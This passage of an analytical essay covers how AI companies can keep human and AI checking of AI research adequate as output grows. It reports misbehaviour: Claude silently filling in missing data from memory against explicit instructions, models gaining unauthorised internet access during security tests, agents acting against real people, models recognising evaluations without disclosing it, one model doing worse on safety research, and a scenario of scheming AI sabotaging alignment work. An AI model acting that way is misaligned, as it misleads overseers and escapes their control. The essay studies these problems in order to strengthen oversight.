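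The gap can mislead because it is a net figure. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet 20 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this. The size of the runaway risk zone, which contains those 20 tasks, is the better measure of danger.

The equation also multiplies the checker's pay by the whole time until the truth emerges, including time spent waiting, because Catalini and colleagues regard the checker as liable until then. That makes sense for a venture capitalist whose investment takes years to succeed or fail. In machine learning, repeating an experiment might take three days of training but only an hour of a researcher's attention. With the same pay of $200 an hour and an experience of 4, the equation puts the cost of that check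 at $3,600, although the researcher's time costs only $200. The model's estimate of the human cost is therefore too high for checks that mostly involve waiting for a computer. It fits better when someone has to judge whether a future system will be safe, because the truth may take years to emerge and a mistake could do harm in the meantime.

### Fewer juniors and recorded verdicts

Catalini and colleagues describe two ways in which automation erodes human checking. They call the first the "missing junior loop". People gain experience by doing routine work, and they lose it if they stop practising:

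change in *S* per year = *T* + *P* − *d* × *S*

Experience settles at (*T* + *P*) / *d*, where *T* is the share of time people spend on work AI could also do, *P* is the share they spend on deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on such work, do no deliberate practice and lose 10% of their experience a year, it settles at 5. If AI takes over most of that work and *T* falls to 0.1, experience eventually falls to 1, and each check costs five times as much. "The ladder is breaking," Catalini says in Murray's MIT Sloan article, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*.

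With these figures, experience falls slowly. It is still 4.3 after two years, and half of the fall takes about seven years. On the Zurich economists' test, AI checkers went from missing most errors to finding nearly all of them in less than two years. Unless experience fades much faster than 10% a year, AI checking would change a great deal before the lost junior work caused a serious shortage. Experience might fade that fast in machine learning, where methods change quickly. At 50% a year, half of the fall takes about 17 months.

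In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues suggest that pay may rise faster than experience. If doubling a checker's experience halves the time needed but multiplies their pay by 2.8, each check costs about 40% more. Less experienced checkers would then be cheaper, and losing experience would shrink the runaway risk zone instead of enlarging it. The equation allows this odd result because it has no term for the quality of a check.

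The second mechanism is the "codifier's curse". When experts correct an AI's answer, review its code or grade its work, they create data that can train the next AI:

growth in knowledge = ordinary research + *β* × *V*

*V* is the time that experts spend on verification and other work that nobody can yet measure, and *β* is how efficiently companies capture what those experts do. Experts as a group might be better off withholding their judgement, but each one can earn good money by selling it, and an expert who refuses will probably lose the work to someone else. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

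DeepSeekMath-V2 trained its proof checker on mathematicians' grades until it no longer needed them. This method works less well where experts disagree, as they did about most of the safety proposals in TASTE. Checkers trained on expert verdicts are therefore likely to replace people first at the lower levels of checking, leaving people to judge what is worthwhile. That would also remove some of the work that teaches people to make such judgements.

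Losing junior work leaves fewer people able to check experiments, but recording expert verdicts also reduces how much checking they need to do. Whether there are too few checkers depends on whether their number or their workload falls faster.

### If AI checking becomes cheaper too

In the basic model, verification is scarce because people do it. Catalini and colleagues also consider what happens if a company can pay AI to check. The cost to verify is then the cheaper of two options:

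cost to verify = the smaller of *w* × *t* / *S* and *x* / *K*

where *x* is the amount of computing an AI check needs. AI checking now gets cheaper exactly as fast as AI execution, since doubling *K* halves the cost of both. Once *x* / *K* falls below the budget, the company can afford to check everything and the measurability gap closes.

Catalini and colleagues think it closes only on paper. They call AI checking a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence, because an AI checker tends to miss the same errors as a similar AI that did the work. Their model includes a measure of alignment, which is how well AI systems do what people intend. Without human effort to maintain it, alignment decays:

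loss of alignment = *η* × gap × current alignment

*η* measures how sensitive alignment is to the gap. If AI does the checking, *η* is multiplied by a "correlation penalty", which is assumed to be much greater than 1.

Taken literally, these equations don't support the warning. If AI checking closes the gap, the loss of alignment is zero however large the penalty is. The warning follows only if AI checking doesn't count toward closing the gap in this equation, which assumes from the start that AI checking doesn't work.

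They don't estimate the penalty either. AI checkers miss some of the same errors, but Litvak's systems together found many more planted errors than the best one found alone.

AI checking can also be worthwhile despite shared blind spots, because the alternative may be hardly any checking. Suppose a person finds 90% of the errors in the results they check, but has time to check only one result in 20, and so finds 4.5% of all errors. An AI that checks every result and finds half the errors does far better. But if false confidence in the AI checks leads the company to nearly double its output, as many errors will get through as before.

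Part of the model's conclusion is also true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count checking as human verification only while nobody can measure it. Once software can do a check, such as running a test that code either passes or fails, they reclassify it as execution. Rerunning published code would already count as execution. The remaining checks will therefore always seem to need people, however few there are. Catalini and colleagues call the boundary a retreating frontier, but the model doesn't predict how quickly it will retreat for any particular kind of checking.

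In *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raises a different objection to the theory. He calls the paper fun and its warning worth taking seriously, but wonders whether it is "theory slop", because the theoretical sections read to him like AI-generated text and seemed to be there mainly for show. He admits that he can't know. Catalini and colleagues list it as a working paper and thank four AI models for help with the manuscript. How they wrote it matters less than whether the equations produce the stated results, and on AI checking they don't. The argument about junior work doesn't depend on those equations and can be tested against some evidence.

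### Hiring of young workers

Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and call it direct evidence of the missing junior loop. The figure comes from a 2025 version of a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their 2026 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extends the data to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that appear in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do or speed up.

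Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs.

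Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. In one comparison, employment growth among the youngest workers was 17.9 percentage points lower in the group most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group. Accounting for how many people in each occupation went to college cuts this gap to 9.1 points. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect.

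Another reason for caution is that employment in the more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The recent gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Some critics attribute the gap to higher interest rates, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among entry-level workers. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. A general slowdown in hiring could hurt young graduates most, since they are looking for a first job, but a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

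Even if AI is the cause, the study provides little direct evidence about people who check machine learning experiments. The exposed occupations include software development and customer service, and most people with a doctorate are older than 25 when they start work. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was only 4.8 points and could be due to chance. Fewer people seem to be entering jobs where they might learn to find errors, and any resulting shortage of experts would come years later.

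These data show no sign that experienced workers are already disappearing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that employment of experienced workers has risen in occupations that depend on knowledge people gain through practice. A shortage of experts should also raise their pay, but base pay has so far changed less than employment. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, though, so the figures could miss a pay rise for AI researchers.

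Anthropic's account of its own hiring fits this pattern. The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* records a June 2026 episode of the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots* in which Clark describes "barbell" hiring. Anthropic takes on more senior people than before, along with early-career people who are used to working with AI. Clark's reason for hiring the senior people is that AI multiplies the value of their experience. He says some teams hire slightly fewer young people, and one new team that had planned to recruit both engineers and legal scholars recruited only the scholars because Claude could do much of the engineering.

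Clark gave no numbers, and "slightly fewer" falls far short of showing that junior staff can no longer become experts. Also, a company that hires more senior staff is moving existing experts from other employers, not adding to the total. It may be taking them from universities or outside evaluators who would otherwise check its work.

### Whether people who use AI learn to find errors

The number of researchers could stay the same while their ability to check experiments declines. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested one way this could happen. They recruited 52 people with more than a year of Python experience and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

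The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which were the closest to checking because people had to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

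How people used the assistant seems to matter. The four participants who repeatedly asked it to debug or verify their code averaged 24%, the lowest of any group. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

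The experiment lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant based on the old GPT-4o model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which need fewer questions and less attention. Researchers who direct agents for years might learn to check in other ways, but an experiment this short can't show whether they do.

In other experiments, the effects of using AI on what people can later do without it range from clearly harmful to clearly helpful, according to a review by Fan (2026), *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, it raised unaided test scores by 0.27. People tended to do better when they used AI for explanations and worse when they used it for answers. Fan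 concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the experiments are small and the large datasets on AI use don't measure learning.

All of these studies are about people learning something new. The evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already have is weaker. Shen and Tamkin cite survey research that links frequent use of AI among knowledge workers to worse critical thinking, but warn that such surveys may not show what AI causes. People who think less critically may use AI more. If AI erodes existing skills, a count of experienced staff would not reveal the loss.

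An example from Anthropic shows how such a loss might affect checking. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, says on the podcast that he asked Claude to download economic statistics for an analysis. Claude couldn't get the data from before 2019 and, without telling him, filled in the figures from memory, which he had repeatedly told it not to do. McCrory thinks people may miss an error like this unless they have enough experience to notice that something looks wrong. Anthropic used to test whether economists applying for jobs could do the analysis themselves, but it now tests whether they can direct an AI and evaluate its work.

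### Moving researchers into checking

Having fewer new recruits would matter less if researchers who no longer run experiments checked them instead. Comparative advantage gives companies a reason to move researchers into checking as long as AI improves faster at running experiments than at checking them. Anthropic's engineers have already made a similar move. When they began to submit eight times as much code, the automated system that tests code and adds it to the codebase broke down. Clark says the engineers then all worked on fixing it, and he expects people to keep moving to whichever step has become the slowest.

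Moving researchers from other work to checking has a limit. If a researcher spends two days of a ten-day research cycle on checking and AI takes over the other eight days of work, the researcher can spend all ten days on checking, five times as much as before. If AI tools also make each check five times faster, the researcher can check 25 times as many results, which would keep up with a 20-fold increase in experiments but not a 50-fold one. Once researchers spend all their time on checking, any further increase has to come from better tools or more people.

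Better tools could make a large difference to whether expert checkers become scarce. In the equation for the cost to verify, halving the time until the truth is known fully offsets halving the checker's experience. AI agents would shorten that time if they could quickly rerun an experiment with a suspected cause removed. Catalini and colleagues count tools that help experts see what AI systems are doing among the forces that could prevent a shortage.

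But somebody still has to choose which cause to remove. If AI can't do that reliably, the benefit of faster reruns depends on people who know where experiments tend to go wrong. Today's researchers can bring that knowledge to checking because they used to run experiments themselves. People who direct agents from their first day at work may have less of it, as the debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest.

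## What follows for human oversight of AI development

If people who have never run experiments are worse at noticing when one has gone wrong, AI companies will become less able to oversee their own research just as AI produces more of it. Chan and colleagues define terms for this problem in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. People oversee AI research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing an agent's output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is how much people are able to provide, which depends on their expertise, time and tools. The oversight gap compares the demand with what people actually do:

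oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity isn't in the formula because a company can leave it unused, through negligence or to save money. Hiring more checkers narrows the gap only if the company gives them time to check.

### Why automation could narrow or widen the gap

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the gap could narrow. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments could spend more time on oversight. AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and companies can monitor agents continuously, which employees wouldn't accept for themselves. AI could also speed up the development of oversight tools. If AI systems made fewer mistakes than people, their work would need less oversight.

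Human oversight could fall further behind what is needed if AI produces results that people can't follow, or makes errors that people tend not to notice. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they need to find its faults. AI also produces more work to review, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision, because the next model may be a bigger jump in capability. Researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

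If companies do nothing, the gap will probably widen. The amount of work grows whether or not anyone plans for it, but most of what could narrow the gap depends on companies choosing to spend time and money on oversight.

To find out, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The most direct is to randomly sample AI-generated code, analyses and training logs, and record how people reviewed each item and what defects turned up later. A rising share of defective items suggests a widening gap. This takes a lot of work, and it counts only the defects somebody eventually finds. A company could also tell an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed copy of its research environment and count how many attempts its oversight catches. That measures the ability to catch sabotage, but not how often an AI would try it unprompted. It would be easier to list the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without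 human approval.

Many of the metrics reveal a problem only after it has developed. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Anthropic's count of the transcripts people review each week measures the oversight achieved, but nobody has estimated how much oversight the work needs, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Fewer checkers and more results

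Suppose a company produces 100 results a week and its staff can check all of them. If output doubles every four months, the company produces 800 results a week a year later, and the same staff can check 12.5% of them. If half of the checkers have left by then, the rest can check 6.25%. Scarcity and speed multiply:

coverage = *s* / 2^(*m*/4)

where *s* is the share of the original checkers who remain and *m* is the number of months.

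Losing half the staff reduces coverage as much as four more months of growth in the number of results. The loss of junior work would probably take years to halve the number of experienced checkers, so at this rate growth is by far the larger problem. If better tools made each check five times faster, the full staff could cover 62.5% of the results after a year instead of 12.5%, but a little over nine months of further growth would bring coverage back down to 12.5%.

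### Harder to measure and harder to test

A company can't check everything, so it needs to know which work its AI does reliably, and that is getting harder to measure. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

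Longer tasks make measurement expensive because someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Those specialists could otherwise be checking experiments. With so few human attempts per task, the results are also imprecise. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A reported horizon of 20 hours could then really be about 9 or 46 hours.

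Tasks that require judgement also need experts to grade the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is closer to checking experiments than designing evaluations is, but philosophy is an extreme case because experiments can't settle most of its arguments.

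A model may also behave differently in a safety test if it suspects that it is being tested, so a researcher could measure its behaviour correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about how it behaves in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this and related problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

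A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses better evidence that this awareness affects behavior, from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved better than it would have otherwise, or by how much.

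Reading what a model writes may not be enough to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

### Auditing AI checkers with planted errors

People can audit an AI checker without redoing its work, by planting errors in the results it receives. If it finds all of them, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

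1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

where *n* is the number of planted errors. With 300 errors and no misses, the limit is about 1%, because a checker that missed 1% of errors would have only a 5% chance of finding all 300. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 errors. Once people have prepared the errors, they can run the same audit on every new version of the checker.

The limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, not to kinds that nobody has thought of. A checker might also recognise the audit and take more care than usual. Or it might do worse on safety research than on other work, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's coding tests. Auditors can reduce both risks by hiding errors in ordinary work and varying how they describe that work.

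Testing a monitor on errors that occurred naturally avoids part of this problem. AISI built an AI monitor to detect models cheating in its evaluations, and tested it on cases that people had already found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower limits, because the monitor may miss other cases.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that an AI search can cover a large number of transcripts and still miss an incident. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in relevant transcripts that its AI search agent had overlooked.

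Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that it flagged. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read all 481 million. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the miss rate because, by the formula above, a search that missed half of such incidents could plausibly have found all four. Claude also did not review the 98% of transcripts that the first scan did not flag, so a test with planted incidents would have to cover both stages.

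### Combining several AI checkers

A second AI checker could find what the first one misses. If each misses a share *p* of errors, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Two checkers that each miss 10% would jointly miss 1% if they were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5. The table also shows how often at least one of them would raise a false alarm, if each wrongly flags 10% of sound results and the false alarms are equally correlated.

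| Correlation | Errors both miss | Sound results that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 16.75% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 12.25% |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second checker nearly halves missed errors, and it may be well worth paying for as AI checks get cheaper. But a company that assumed the two checkers were independent would expect 10 missed errors in every 1,000 and get 55. Independent checkers also raise the most false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

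The correlation between real AI checkers is probably far from zero. In one study, nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44 by the usual formula. Those judges weren't looking for errors in experiments, so the figure is only a rough guide. A company could measure the correlation on its own work by giving the same planted errors to both checkers, although both could still miss the same errors that nobody planted. A human may be a better second checker, because people and AI are likely to miss different things.

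### Keeping the highest-stakes judgements for people

People could leave routine checks to AI but keep control of decisions such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. There are few such decisions, so experts could spend days on each. Carlsmith points out that people needn't hold up the rest of the research, because they could evaluate it as AI produces it and intervene only when they find a problem.

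But large decisions rest on many small results. Suppose a decision to release a model depends on 200 safety tests that only AI has checked. In the earlier example, 0.3% of the results that passed a checker with 99% recall were flawed. At that rate, there is a 45% chance that at least one of the 200 is flawed, assuming the flaws are independent. Most flaws wouldn't change the decision, but people who see only a summary can't tell which ones would.

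Human approval can also become a formality. Chan and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match what happens in practice. They suggest asking researchers, after each major decision, whether they adopted an AI's recommendation without significant changes. If they usually did, the AI may have been right each time, or the researchers may have stopped judging for themselves. A company could find out which by occasionally giving them a recommendation with a planted flaw.

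This response works best if people can recognise a high-stakes judgement before they make it. A minor experiment that seems to show a monitoring method is reliable may matter a great deal two years later, after several safety assessments have relied on it.

### Giving outside auditors access

Outside auditors' success doesn't depend on a company's next release, and they may ask about things its staff take for granted. Anthropic found the transcripts its search had missed only because it was assembling material to share with METR. In July 2026 Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

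Auditors need to see enough evidence to reach a conclusion, and they need to be able to explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, but the agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's word, although they can't check the reasoning.

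Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that auditors can no longer test adequately for behaviour such as deception by seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, because models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. White-box access would let auditors examine what happens inside a model. Anthropic needed this kind of access to estimate how often test awareness had influenced Mythos 5.2's choices.

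An annual audit may also be too slow. If a company's output doubles every four months, an auditor who examined only the first eight months of a year would miss more than half of that year's results. Auditors also need the same scarce expertise as the companies' own checkers. Hiring from those companies makes the checking more independent but may not increase the total amount of expert checking. The strongest case for auditors is therefore that they can test whether a company's checking works, for example by planting errors of their own. This takes far fewer people than repeating the company's checks.

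### Slowing development to the pace of checking

Companies could also produce fewer results, or wait to act on them until someone has checked them. Carlsmith thinks the most frightening scenarios are those where AI labour greatly speeds up work on capabilities while making AI safe still depends on human work, which is slow and which few people can do. Unless safety turns out to need little of that work, those people would run out of time. He therefore considers restraint extremely important, but doubts that the world could achieve it on a large scale, such as through a sustained global pause.

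AISI's pause in testing in 2026 is a small example of work waiting for safeguards. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its security tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest security tests and committed to live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a review of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* reports that AISI had resumed most of its evaluations by 1 October. Waiting would be harder for a company, which may fall behind its competitors if it waits alone, whereas AISI is a government body with no customers to lose. AISI also knew which safeguards it was waiting for, and it is less clear how much checking would be enough.

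A modest slowdown would also leave most results unchecked. If output doubled every eight months instead of every four, the staff in the coverage example would check 35% of the results after a year instead of 12.5%. Coverage falls whenever output grows faster than checking. It might be more practical to let cheap experiments go ahead and delay only the steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model, until people have checked the results those steps rely on. Developers that waited would still lose ground to competitors, but delaying a release by a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than a general pause.

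### How correct studies can add up to a wrong safety assessment

All these responses might catch most individual errors, but a company could still be wrong about whether its next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess the next. Researchers and AI agents combine their studies into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the system, which then helps to assess its successor. An undetected mistake in one round can therefore affect all the later ones.

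The assessment can be wrong because individual studies contain unfamiliar errors that reviewers miss, or arguments that people can't follow.

A conclusion drawn from several studies can be wrong even when each study is accurate within its stated uncertainty, if whoever combines them misjudges how much they depend on each other. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of making a dangerous system look safe. If they are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every study will make the system look safe. The chance that all ten mislead is then about 5%, and adding a hundred more studies based on the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

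Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such dependence more common, because agents may share the same weights, training data and training methods. Hidden connections are also harder to find in a larger body of research. Using only a few key studies would make the connections simpler, but if an agent selects the studies, people have to trust its selection. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

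Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would probably weaken the evidence for both claims. The report also includes a review by Claude, which could find mistakes that people missed but might share the assumptions of other Claude models that helped with the research.

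Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same weakness, since reviewers share biases and methods too. They argue that AI is likely to make the problem worse, but haven't measured by how much. If AI studies were no more dependent on each other than human studies are, much of the case against automation in particular would disappear, though the problem of combining evidence would remain.

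Carlsmith had already argued more hopefully in 2025 that AI could do a huge amount of the experimental alignment research that people can evaluate reasonably well, including work on detecting scheming and on how models generalise from tasks that people can check to tasks they can't. On this view, people only need to get as far as AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top experts, and then they can solve the rest of the problem with its help. Carlsmith warns that this is much harder if the AI is already scheming, because it might sabotage the research or hold back its best work.

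Bowkis and colleagues are less willing to rely on such generalisation, but they propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One AI could hide errors in a collection of research papers while people try to find them with another AI's help. Non-specialists could use AI to judge work that specialists can reliably evaluate, which would show whether the help leads them to the right answers. An agent could make a large body of research easier to check by replacing it with a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Methods from safety engineering can map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but only where someone has identified the connection.

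### How AI checking could make oversight stronger

Optimists about AI checking can point out that human oversight was never complete. Reviewers rarely rerun experiments, employers don't monitor employees continuously, and errors survived for decades in a mathematical proof that specialists had studied closely. An AI checker could examine the code, data and logs behind every result. If it repeatedly missed one kind of error, developers could correct every copy at once, whereas a company has to train its human reviewers one at a time.

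Human checks could also become more informative even as they cover a smaller share of the work. Suppose an AI checker passes 700 of the 800 weekly results in the coverage example, and the remaining half of the staff check a random sample of 50 of those each week. If they find no flaws in 300 checks over six weeks, and their own checks are reliable, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the passed results are flawed. The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of results sampled, not on their share of the total, so the same 300 checks would support the same conclusion if output were ten times larger.

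If people notice only 60% of flaws, the same 300 checks would put the limit at about 1.7%. The staff would also have no time for the 100 results the AI flags each week, so they would need more people or another AI checker for those.

People also need to remain able to oversee the AI that does the checking. Drawing on interviews with 25 experts, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that current oversight methods largely work well on today's systems, but that the conditions they rely on are likely to weaken and newer methods aren't yet ready to replace them. One danger is that companies will adopt models that reason entirely in their internal activity instead of in text that people can read. The experts disagree about whether such models will become the norm. Companies can influence this, since they choose which models to build and can track whether oversight is getting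 harder.

The optimistic view is most convincing for ordinary capabilities research, where the alternative is often no check and a company can recover from a few mistakes. In the sampling example, a 1% limit still allows about 40 flawed results among the 4,200 that passed in six weeks. If one of those is the test that wrongly cleared a dangerous model, a low average error rate won't help, and a random sample of 300 would probably not include it.
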